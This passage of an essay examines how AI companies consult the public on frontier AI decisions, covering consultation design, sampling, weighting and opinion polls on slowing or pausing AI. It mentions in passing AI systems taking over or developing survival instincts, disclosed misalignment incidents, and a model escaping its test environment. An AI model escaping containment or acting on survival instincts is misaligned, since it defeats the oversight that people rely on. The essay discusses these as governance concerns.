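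The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that participants wanted regulation, cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, and worried about misuse and about relying too much on technology that people don't understand. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance came first. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth. It came third among the categories that named a type of harm, after misuse and poor or untruthful performance.

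A statement's score shows how it did against the other statements, not how many people agreed with it. The comparison with nuclear weapons may have done badly because people thought it went too far, or because it didn't fit the sentence it was meant to complete. The winning statement makes two points, one about understanding AI and one about overreliance. The organisers took overreliance as its main message and proposed tests for it under the category on thinking skills. But that category came only twelfth, while understanding came second, so voters may have cared more about understanding AI than about overreliance.

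Six participants who had volunteered to say more then met with OpenAI at a roundtable. One said that AI might weaken people's ability to think independently, as satellite navigation has weakened their ability to find their way. Another feared that governments would rely on AI until people lost control over their own lives. The project's recommendations included evaluating models for overreliance, monitoring them after release, and creating more forums for public input tied to actual decisions.

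OpenAI, which had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the roundtable, replied in the same report. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing, including its grants for democratic inputs. It also said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It didn't name any decision about training or release that the results would change, but the organisers had not asked about any such decision.

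One participant tried to raise the question of whether to build AI at all, with a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The moderators removed it because they had agreed in advance to exclude statements they could not act on, along with duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements. OpenAI, which was the audience, could have acted on it, though the removal is understandable for a team designing tests, since no test corresponds to the statement. The moderators kept the opposite statement, that AI should "run wild", and it ranked last, but how the removed statement would have ranked is unknown.

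### The objection that companies ask how and not whether

In November 2026 Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, argued that this kind of omission is typical, and that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but not whether it should exist. It argued that a democratic process for a technology as transformative as Amodei expects would begin with the decision to build it, which companies have already made for everyone. It considered the consultation of 1,000 Americans about Claude's constitution little more than "market research", because Anthropic was free to use the answers however it liked.

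The author also predicts that no public would vote to build machines meant to replace human labour. The polls do not show this, since someone who wants a pause until there are safeguards may want the technology afterwards. But the objection would hold even if the prediction were wrong, because a company that expects people to say yes has no good reason to leave out the question.

Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. If others would go ahead anyway, a public vote against one company's project would not stop the technology from being built.

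However, it is disputed whether others would go ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out the view of the AI Futures Project, a research group, that AI research should pause as soon as possible. Governments would use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and work would resume slowly only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Since informed people disagree about what is feasible, a company should not write its questions as if the matter were settled. It could ask whether developers should stop if their main foreign competitors also stopped. Amodei's other two reasons, about benefits and safety, involve weighing gains against dangers, which the public can do.

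The six decisions give the public more precise questions than "Should AI exist?", which is too blunt now that companies have built so much AI. People can say whether a company should train its next model at a given level of risk, with given safeguards, this year or later. A "no" would be a real decision against going ahead, but no one would have to give up the AI they already use.

### Whether the public could handle these decisions

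Kent's distinction between the size of a risk and its acceptability also applies to these questions, which companies perhaps keep to themselves because they consider them too technical. Specialists have to establish whether Astra can break into a hardened operating system, and the public can then judge whether the benefits of releasing it justify the danger. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang describes plans for a US public assembly on AI. Expert witnesses would write short memos and answer questions, and participants would recommend a framework for managing AI risk without first having to pass a test. Surveys before and after would measure how much they learned. The assembly would brief people who lack knowledge instead of excluding them, but because its topics are health care and face recognition, it cannot show that the same briefing would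 work for loss of control.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A company cannot show thousands of people how a model exploits an unpatched flaw. But people don't need those details to judge the risk, and much of what they need is already public, including Astra's Critical designation and its refusal rate. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models behaved in unintended ways, along with six previously unreported incidents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said that decisions about AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine. Yet one of the incidents dated from October 2025, and the public cannot help decide what to do about problems that companies disclose 11 months late.

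According to Obsolete, Amodei suggested in February that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't involve them yet because legislatures are so slow. In September he said that joint oversight by democratic governments would be "the work of years". He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, so on his timetable the public might get its say only after companies had made the main decisions.

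The time available for consultation depends on the decision. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is too little time to consult an assembly. But OpenAI had 25 days between concluding that Astra might be at the Critical level and declaring its safeguards sufficient, which is longer than the two weeks the 2023 vote took. Anthropic's February change responded to competition in general, not to an emergency, and could probably have waited a few months.

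Faster methods exist, but they usually leave less time to think. Landemore points out that companies could already put one question to hundreds of millions of people in the same week. The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that panels chosen by lottery can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technological change, but one of its examples, the French climate convention, took seven long weekends. A standing panel that had learned the basics might be faster, but the essay's examples don't show this.

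### Setting limits and reviewing conduct

A different reply gives the public an important role but not a vote on every case. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks. Citizens' assemblies are well suited to saying what society values and how much risk it will bear. Experts should diagnose technical incidents, because that work is urgent and specialised and may involve dangerous information. Officials should respond to emergencies within limits that an assembly has helped set in advance. Afterwards, an assembly should review whether the institutions acted legitimately.

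This would suit OpenAI's pauses well. An assembly could have decided in advance that a company must stop training when a model escapes its test environment, and restart only after outsiders have verified the repairs. OpenAI's engineers would then have found and fixed the flaws without the public needing to understand the configuration error, and the assembly would later have checked whether the company followed the rule.

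Xiyue's proposal does not answer the "whether" objection, however. It lets the public decide how much risk to bear, and a public that will bear very little may rule out a project. The proposal also has no obvious place for planned decisions about a particular model. OpenAI had weeks to consider releasing Astra, and that decision was neither an emergency nor a technical diagnosis. A general limit would settle such a case only if it were precise. If an assembly asked only for "sufficient" safeguards, the company would still decide what was sufficient.

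It also matters who can change the limits. Anthropic's pledge to pause was a limit of this kind, but Anthropic had written it and could remove it when competition made it hard to keep. If an assembly had set the limit, and Anthropic had agreed to go back to the assembly before changing it, the company would have had to persuade outsiders that its new reasoning was right.

### Ways to open the agenda

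The simplest way to let the public influence the agenda is to let participants write some of the items. The 2023 vote shows that this can work even when organisers have prepared 92 statements. But the organisers still choose the opening sentence and the moderation rules. They could reduce this problem by publishing every statement they remove, with the reason, and by holding a second round in which late statements get as many votes as early ones. They could also start with a more open question. Landemore suggests asking people what AI should never be allowed to do, which leaves room for answers about training as well as chatbots.

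Participants may not know which decisions a company is about to make, but an independent agenda panel could find out. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists a related option, an expert group with money to commission public deliberation on AI from existing bodies. For example, the group could ask a standing citizens' assembly on climate change to consider AI's effects on the environment. Experts would then choose the questions instead of the companies, but experts have blind spots too. Ordinary citizens can also choose the topics, as a standing council drawn by lottery has done for citizens' assemblies in the German-speaking part of Belgium since 2019. For frontier AI, an agenda panel would need advance notice of major training runs, releases and policy changes.

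A petition trigger lets people outside the process force a question onto the agenda by collecting enough signatures. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures within 18 months lead to a national vote on a constitutional amendment. A petition trigger is the only one of these methods that works even if the organisers and the panel both want to avoid a subject. But it favours people with money, time and an organisation behind them, and it is hard to adapt to the whole world. The Swiss threshold is about 2% of the country's voters, and 2% of the world's adults would be more than 100 million people. A much lower number would be practical, but one well-organised country could reach it alone, so the rule would have to require signatures from several regions.

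The last method is a standing option to reject the project. Every question about training or releasing a more capable model would include answers such as "do not do this", "not yet" and "only if other developers accept the same limits". Organisers would report these answers separately, because wanting a six-month delay is very different from wanting the technology never to exist. Some people would choose rejection to protest against a company they dislike, and follow-up questions could help identify them. Adding the option takes almost no effort and does not oblige the company to follow the result. It should take priority over the other three methods, which can still produce a long list of questions about how to build a model that most people would rather not have.

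## Drawing a sample of the world's people

A consultation depends on who answers its questions as well as on how good the questions are. No company can interview eight billion people, so it has to draw a sample. The organisers define the population they want to describe, find a list or pool from which to draw people, select some of them, persuade them to take part, and weight their answers. The later steps usually don't correct a mistake made in an early one.

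### Defining the population

If a decision might kill everyone, the population to sample is everyone alive, or in practice every adult and perhaps older teenagers. Companies often sample a narrower population. Anthropic's Public Record represents only US residents, and its interviews represent Claude users at most.

Organisers also have to decide how much weight to give each person. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) propose a measure of how closely a survey's participants match the world's population. They count every person equally, whatever their nationality, but acknowledge that a survey on AI governance might instead give more weight to countries with more AI capability or more influence over regulation. That could make sense for a survey about technical standards, but it would be hard to defend for one about how large a risk of extinction is acceptable,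 because an Indian has as much to lose as an American.

Counting people equally conflicts with counting countries equally. In spring 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 41,483 people in 35 countries, about 1,000 in each. As the Collective Intelligence Project points out, Singapore, with 5.8 million people, had about as many respondents as India, with 1.4 billion. Equal samples are a sensible way to compare the two countries but an inefficient way to describe their combined population. If places were allocated strictly by population, India would get about 240 times as many as Singapore, and a survey of ordinary size would include hardly any Singaporeans. As a compromise, Hadfield and Konya propose allocating places by the square root of each group's population, which would give India about 16 times as many as Singapore.

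### Finding a frame

A sampling frame is the list or pool from which organisers draw participants, so nobody outside it can be in the sample. No complete frame exists for the world's people, so organisers have to choose among incomplete ones.

In the most thorough method, organisers pick census districts at random, giving populous districts a higher chance, then pick households within each district and one adult within each household, and send an interviewer to the door. This is slow and expensive, but it reaches people who have neither a phone nor the internet. Telephone surveys are cheaper. For its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, the UN Development Programme surveyed about 1,000 people per country between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly by phone. In some countries its pollster dialled random numbers and used quotas for age, gender and education. The cheapest source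 of respondents is an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for money.

An online panel excludes people who do not use the internet. According to ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, 6.3 billion people use the internet, which is 76% of the world's population, and 2 billion do not. People in poorer countries and rural areas are more likely to be offline. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in towns and cities but 63% in the countryside. It is also slightly higher among men than women. Telephone surveys miss many of the same people, because only 57% of those aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

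Language also narrows the sampling frame, because even people with a good connection cannot take part if the organisers have not translated the questions into a language they understand. The world has about 7,000 living languages, and a consultation in seven of them, even seven large ones, excludes many people who speak only a local language. These people often live in the countryside and have little schooling, so surveys tend to miss them for several reasons at once.

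These problems can be solved, but solving them is expensive. Gallup has run its World Poll since 2005 and claims nationally representative data for more than 140 countries, which together have over 95% of the world's adults. A company that wanted to know what people without the internet think about AI could commission questions from an organisation like Gallup. It would be harder to give those people briefings and time to discuss, but a company that consults only online is choosing to save money by leaving them out.

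### Selecting people

In a probability sample, everyone on the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance. Statisticians can then calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. If opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For 1,000 people, that is 3.1 points. The size of the population hardly matters, so a random sample of 1,000 people has about the same margin of error for the whole world as for Belgium.

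The calculation assumes that the people selected take part, but many refuse. Refusals bias the results when the people who refuse would have answered differently from those who agree. The response rate is a poor sign of quality, though organisers often report it as one, because the research that Hadfield and Konya cite found little systematic relationship between response rates and bias.

In a quota sample, organisers decide in advance how many women, pensioners or graduates they need, and accept willing people until each quota is full. For the Public Record, YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity within each US state and filled them from its online panel. Nobody has a known chance of selection, so the margin of error depends on the assumption that panel members think like other people of the same age, gender, education and race. This is close enough to true for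 many questions, but it is less safe for questions about technology, because people who answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with computers than other people are.

Sortition, the lottery that fills citizens' assemblies, combines random selection with quotas. Organisers typically send invitations to thousands of random addresses. Only a small percentage of the recipients volunteer, and they tend to be older and better educated than the rest. The organisers then draw the assembly from the volunteers, using quotas to restore the balance, so they cannot give every volunteer the same chance of a seat. Suppose half of a country's adults are graduates, and 150 graduates and 50 non-graduates volunteer for 40 seats. The organisers need 20 of each, so a graduate has a 13% chance of a seat and a non-graduate has a 40% chance.

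With one quota, this inequality is easy to calculate. With six or seven overlapping quotas, a computer has to search for groups that satisfy all of them at once, and a crude search can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of selection even when the quotas don't require it. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, by Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2021), presents an algorithm that finds many assemblies that meet the quotas, from which organisers draw one by lottery. The algorithm sets the lottery's odds to raise the lowest individual chance as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. On data from ten real assemblies, it made volunteers' chances substantially fairer than the best earlier method did. Organisers had already used it to fill more than 40 assemblies when the paper was published.

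When organisers draw an assembly by fair lottery from volunteers, they learn nothing about the people who didn't respond to the invitation. If volunteers worry more about AI than other people of the same age and education, the assembly's members will too. One remedy is a quota for attitudes. The UK's 2020 climate assembly had one for how concerned people were about climate change, and an assembly on AI could do the same for concern about AI.

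A single assembly for the whole world would also have too few seats to include every country. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the world's population, a country with 1% of that population would have a 37% chance of having no member. Regional quotas help, as does drawing locations first and then people from each one, which the Global Assembly on the climate crisis did in 2021. But most countries would have no member whatever the method.

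### What weighting repairs

Even careful organisers end up with too many people of one kind and too few of another. They can correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a worldwide survey and a third of them are American. A technology company's survey could plausibly be this skewed. OpenAI's 2025 exercise drew its roughly 1,000 participants from only 19 countries. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so each American answer should get a weight of 0.04 ÷ 0.333, or 0.12, and every other answer a weight of 0.96 ÷ 0.667, or 1.44. If 60% of the Americans and 40% of everyone else wanted a company to release a model, the raw result would be 47% in favour and the weighted result 41%.

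The weighted result is closer to the truth but less precise than it looks, because it depends mostly on 667 people and not on 1,000. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out the cost in the 1960s in terms of effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise:

effective size = n ÷ Σ(qᵢ² ÷ pᵢ)

Here n is the number of respondents, qᵢ is a group's share of the population, and pᵢ is its share of the sample. In the example, the sum is 0.04² ÷ 0.333 + 0.96² ÷ 0.667 = 1.387. Dividing 1,000 by 1.387 gives an effective sample size of about 720, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 percentage points to about 3.7.

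That is a modest loss of effective sample size, but it comes from only one correction. The 667 other people will not match the world outside the United States either, and each further correction adds to the loss. The loss also depends heavily on whether a group is too large or too small in the sample, which the Collective Intelligence Project illustrates with a group that is off by a factor of ten in either direction. The table applies Kish's formula to samples of 1,000.

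| Group's share of the population | Group's share of the sample | Weight per answer | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 33.3% | 0.12 | 721 | ±3.7 points |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 917 | ±3.2 points |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 550 | ±4.2 points |

Recruiting too few people from a group is worse than recruiting too many, which only wastes some interviews. When ten respondents have to represent a hundred, two unusual people among the ten shift the whole result. A company that recruits easily in California but with difficulty in rural Pakistan should therefore spend its recruiting money in Pakistan.

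The Public Record deliberately accepted a similar loss of precision. A simple random sample of its size, 51,993 people, would have a margin of error of 0.4 points, but Anthropic reports 0.6, which corresponds to an effective sample size of roughly half that number. Most of the loss probably comes from interviewing about as many people in small states as in large ones. This allows Anthropic to report results for each state, although the margin for Wyoming is 9.1 points.

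Weighting can't correct for a group with nobody in the sample, because there are no answers to weight. Suppose 60% of people online would accept some risk from AI, but only 40% of people offline would. Since 76% of humanity is online, the true figure would be about 55%. An online survey would give 60%, whether it had a thousand respondents or a hundred million. The error is the share of people left out multiplied by the difference in acceptance between them and the people included, which here is 0.24 × 20, or nearly five points.

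Organisers may hope to fix this by giving more weight to people who resemble the missing ones, such as poor or rural respondents. This works only if poor people with the internet think like poor people without it. They may well think differently about AI, because people who have never used a chatbot have formed their opinion of AI in some other way. The Public Record has a small version of this problem. Anthropic describes the survey as covering the American internet population but weights it to match all residents. This is sound only if offline Americans agree with similar Americans who are online.

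### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has tried repeatedly to consult something like a worldwide sample about AI. Its Global Dialogues recruit about 1,000 people per round from an online panel run by the company Prolific. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, participants spend 15 to 60 minutes per session answering questions on a platform called Remesh, where they can also write their own answers and vote on other people's.

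Banks (2025) describes the recruitment in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, an article on Prolific's website. Prolific groups countries into regions and allocates places in proportion to each region's population. If 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the places go there. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has many members. If a region has few members, anyone from there can take a place, first come, first served. Staff monitor the quotas, advertise again where a region lags and sometimes message members directly. The questions are available in seven languages.

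The first-come rule keeps the regional totals right, but one country with many Prolific members can fill most of a region's places. The rule also favours people who check the site often.

Hadfield and Konya count about 7,500 participants in the first seven rounds, with between 971 and 1,280 in each. The project's own totals vary. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives "more than 6,000" for the same seven rounds, while its page on democracy and AI gives more than 10,000 for six. For the eighth round, the organization's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports 1,041 participants in 64 countries, but the project's site on representativeness lists 904.

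The Global Dialogues include about 16 people per country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so the project cannot show what Kenyans or Peruvians think. The project accepts this and says it looks for regional patterns.

Hadfield and Konya's index measures how well the whole sample matches the world. It equals one minus half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population, so a perfect match scores 1. Over seven rounds, the Global Dialogues averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent. For country, gender and age combined, the average was only 0.34, which means that about two-thirds of the sample would have to belong to different groups for it to match the world. But with 2,699 such groups, even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could score only 0.79, and the Global Dialogues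 achieved about 43% of that maximum.

Weighting the participants to match the world on those three characteristics would leave an average effective sample size of 189 and a margin of error of about 7 points. Weighting by country and by urban or rural home would leave only about 96, because so few participants live in the countryside. Hadfield and Konya's formula also drops respondents who match no group in the population data, which, judging from their published numbers, removes about half of them. Without that loss, weighting would leave around 350. But the formula ignores population groups with no participants, so even the figure of 189 applies only to the part of humanity that the survey reached.

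Results can look more certain than they are. In the eighth round, 52% preferred a future with guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one with a guaranteed income. With an effective sample size of 189, the margin of error on that 13-point lead is about 13 points. Guaranteed jobs also led in every region with a sizeable sample, though only narrowly in North America, so the preference is probably real among people like the participants, but its size among the world's people is much less certain.

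The World Values Survey uses probability sampling and interviews about 58,000 people per wave, but in only about 40 countries. Because it leaves out so many countries, it scores 0.20 on country, gender and age combined, lower than the Global Dialogues, yet its effective sample size is about 5,700. It also does better on the characteristics that tend to separate people online from people offline. For urban or rural home alone, the Collective Intelligence Project gives it 0.85 and the Global Dialogues 0.63. With only two categories, a score of 0.63 means that the rural share of the Global Dialogues sample is about 37 percentage points too low.

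The project has described its sample in very different ways. Its index for 2025 called the participants "a representative sample of the globe", and it told a reader who asked about methods that one round was a "stratified representative sample". About the eighth round, it wrote that the survey was not a nationally representative poll, that participants needed reliable internet access, and that they were mostly young and urban, with 67% under 35. The eighth-round description is the accurate one. The sample can fairly be called representative in that it has about the right proportions of men and women and roughly the right proportions from each continent, but this does not show that the participants think as the world does.

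This matters most for questions about AI itself. In the eighth round, 98% of participants encountered AI at least once a week, and the project concluded that "for most of the world" the debate about whether AI will affect the economy was already settled. But the participants had all signed up to an online platform to do paid tasks. The two billion people who are not online could not have joined, and they are the least likely to have encountered AI.

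The Global Dialogues are still useful as advice, because a concern that turns up in Africa, Asia and South America is worth a company's attention even if nobody knows exactly how many people share it. Unlike most of the company exercises, the project also publishes its data and its poor scores, so readers can check its claims.

### Why a huge sample can still be wrong

If 1,000 people are too few to describe each country, asking a million may not help, and vaccine surveys from 2021 show why. Two surveys asked Americans whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One recruited Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week. The other, by the US Census Bureau, received about 75,000 every two weeks. Health authorities were counting actual doses, so for once researchers could check how accurate the survey answers were.

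*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys. In May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's by 14. A simple random sample of 250,000 people would have had a margin of error of 0.2 points. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses a week gave reliable estimates. Ipsos recruits its panel from random postal addresses and provides internet access to people who have none.

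The study uses a formula for the error of any sample:

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, and σ measures how much people's answers vary. The important term is ρ, the correlation between responding to the survey and giving a particular answer, in this case being vaccinated. Random selection keeps ρ very close to zero. When people select themselves, ρ can be larger, and a large population magnifies the resulting error. For 250,000 respondents out of about 250 million American adults, the square root is about 32 and σ is about 0.5, so a correlation of only 0.01, which few researchers would notice, produces an error of 16 points. Bradley and colleagues show that a survey of 250,000 people can be no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten.

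Unlike the vaccine researchers, the organisers of a consultation on AI could be wrong by 17 points and never find out, because nobody keeps an official count of how many people would accept a given risk of extinction.

Anthropic's 80,508 interviews have the same weakness. The company invited everyone with a Claude account, so the participants selected themselves twice, first by becoming Claude users and then by accepting the invitation. Landemore puts Claude's users in the tens of millions, so fewer than one in a hundred accepted.

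About 23,000 interviews, or 29%, came from North America, which has about 5% of the world's people. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 16% but supplied only about 2,000 interviews, or 2.5%. Weighting by region could easily correct this imbalance, and a rough calculation from UN population figures suggests it would leave an effective sample size of about 30,000, with a margin of error under one point. But the African responses, given about six times the weight, would still come only from Claude users who like to talk to AI interviewers, so they would not represent Africans in general.

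Anthropic says that the participants had already found enough value in Claude to keep using it, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Of those interviewed, 67% were positive about AI overall, and the figure was at least 60% in every country. Only 6.7% raised concerns about extinction or loss of control. That may be because few people worry about such things, because worried people avoid Claude, or because the interview steered participants towards their own lives. More interviews of the same kind could not distinguish between these explanations.

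The interviews are much better at revealing experiences that nobody would have thought to put on a questionnaire. A Ukrainian user who cannot speak described building a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk to friends. Comparing groups of users can also suggest patterns to check in other data. Educators were two and a half to three times as likely as the average participant to have seen AI weaken someone's thinking first-hand, presumably their students'. In the Public Record, which had a much better sample, educators were also among the occupational groups most worried about dependence on AI. This agreement makes the finding more believable than it would be from the 80,508 interviews alone.

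### Consulting the world through chatbots

The first stage of Landemore's plan, the worldwide consultation through chatbots, could reach a very large number of people. OpenAI passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Google's Gemini had more than 900 million, and Meta reported a billion for its assistant. Many people use more than one, so the totals overlap, and someone with three accounts might vote three times. The three services are also unavailable in mainland China, where about one in six of the world's people live, so Chinese companies would have to take part too.

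Suppose a billion adults, about a sixth of the world's total, use chatbots and all of them answer a poll. The margin of error would be 0.003 percentage points, but the other five-sixths would still be missing. If the share willing to accept a risk were 20 points higher among users than among other adults, the poll would overstate the world's willingness by nearly 17 points.

How much users differ from the general public depends on the question. In the Public Record, about 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than the general public did, worried less about every harm listed, and were much less likely to say that development should slow down or stop. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all Americans. A poll of only these heavy users would have been about right on government involvement but misleading on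 whether to slow down, one of the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk. Ordinary chatbot users probably differ less from the public, but nobody can tell which of their answers are representative without also asking people who do not use chatbots.

Landemore accepts that the participants might be unrepresentative and that the result would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations kept the documents and corrected the exclusion. This is a reasonable defence of a statement of principles, which people can revise. It is a much weaker defence of a decision to risk extinction, since the people left out might never get the chance to correct it.

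She also suggests reporting the results by region, which would keep the large number of American and European users from outweighing everyone else, though it would not make the users in each region typical of the people who live there.

The proposal would be stronger if the companies used chatbots to collect ideas and probability samples to measure how many people hold each opinion. Hundreds of millions of people could answer open questions in their own words, which would produce a wider range of ideas than a few thousand people could. Organisers would turn the most common and most surprising answers into survey questions. Interviewers would then put these, in person or by telephone, to probability samples of a few thousand people, including people who are offline. The results would also show how far chatbot users differ from everyone else. The companies could also draw a random sample of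 their own users and follow up repeatedly with those who don't reply, which would reduce the second kind of self-selection in Anthropic's interviews.

### People no sample can reach

No sampling method can reach some of the people with the most at stake, including future people and very young children, but organisers can ask others to stand in for them. Parents can answer for young children. In Japan, organisers of local planning exercises have asked some residents to imagine that they live several decades from now and to argue for what they would then want, which can make people think further ahead. Stand-ins may find questions about extinction easy, since most children presumably want to grow up. It is harder to say how much risk a child would accept in return for a cure for a disease, or what people born in 2100 would think of a ten-year delay. Stand-ins have to answer such questions from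 their own values, and adults do not always want for children what they want for themselves. In the Global Dialogues, 54.5% of parents used AI companions, while 73.1% of all respondents wanted to discourage children from becoming attached to AI. That view may be wise, but organisers should report it as adults' opinion about children and not count it as children's votes.

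## Asking about catastrophic risk and informing the people who answer

Even a perfectly drawn sample can mislead a company, because people's answers depend on how the organisers word the question and on what people know when they answer it. Hardly anyone has had to decide how large a chance of catastrophe to accept. Organisers can question people without preparing them, as opinion pollsters do, or inform them first, as in a deliberative poll.

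### What Americans say about the pace of AI

Pollsters often ask whether AI is developing too fast. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, most US adults said it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Earlier in the year, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gave a similar result. A poll of registered voters reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* also had a similar result, but it asked about the use of AI, not its development.

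| Poll | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News, early 2026 | Registered voters | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

Pew and AP-NORC, polling in February and October, found nearly the same share of Americans saying AI was advancing "too fast". Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said "too fast". The AP-NORC figures add up to 99%, so almost everyone must have picked an answer. It is unclear from these two polls whether Americans became less worried over the summer or whether unsure people mostly say "about right" when they have to choose.

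Other polls differ more. In May, 71% told The Economist and YouGov that AI was developing too fast, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that only half of voters in a poll said so. That is a gap of about 21 points within four months, on what sounds like the same question. Still, in the three polls in the table, people who thought AI was developing too fast outnumbered those who thought it was developing too slowly by at least eight to one. Respondents also preferred caution in a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for more caution. In that poll, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

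A company also needs to know what people who say AI development is "too fast" would do about it. Some pollsters ask people to choose between two policies. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Earlier that year, 77% of respondents to the Axios Harris poll said companies should get AI right even if this meant slower progress, and 23% wanted rapid progress despite errors (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025).

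These questions make caution look more popular than it may be. Few people favour errors, and someone who likes the present speed but wants a few more rules has to choose the careful side. The AI Policy Institute went further in a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by describing the careful approach as one that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose it, which is unsurprising given that description.

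### Slowing, pausing and forbidding

Americans seem to give contradictory answers about stopping AI. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS in September 2026, very few wanted to stop it completely, and the general preference was to slow down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Yet in the poll Austin cites, 63% favoured a pause until safeguards were in place. In a 2023 survey of 1,118 Americans, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults and reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

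All of these answers can be sincere because the questions are about different things. "AI" includes the chatbot someone used this morning, while superintelligence is something they have only heard about. A pause "until safeguards are in place" is also temporary, unlike a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who want proof of safety first and people who would oppose superintelligence whatever the proof. Good evidence of safety might satisfy the first group but never the second, so a company producing it would need to know the size of each.

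Competition with China causes a similar difficulty. Most of the CBS respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (also reported in Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while slightly under half thought this about competing with China. People can endorse both goals when they rate them separately, but a government that can achieve only one needs to know which they would give up. The 2023 superintelligence poll presented five versions of the argument that America should build the technology before China does, and a majority rejected each one. But an advocacy group wrote those questions too, and nobody seems to have asked the public about the same choice in wording that both sides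 accepted beforehand.

### Attitudes in other countries

In spring 2025, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 59% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said these products made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous, so American polls are a poor guide to global opinion.

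These questions were about products and services, and a person can enjoy an AI translation app while fearing what a much more powerful system might do. So a company can't tell from the answers how many Indonesians would support a pause in frontier AI.

A pollster who did ask people in 30 countries about a pause would have to be careful with the word "government". Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. If more Singaporeans than Americans supported a government-enforced pause, they might do so because they trusted their government more, not because they feared AI more. Asking separately whether a pause is desirable and who should enforce it would help distinguish these explanations.

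### Questions about extinction and small chances

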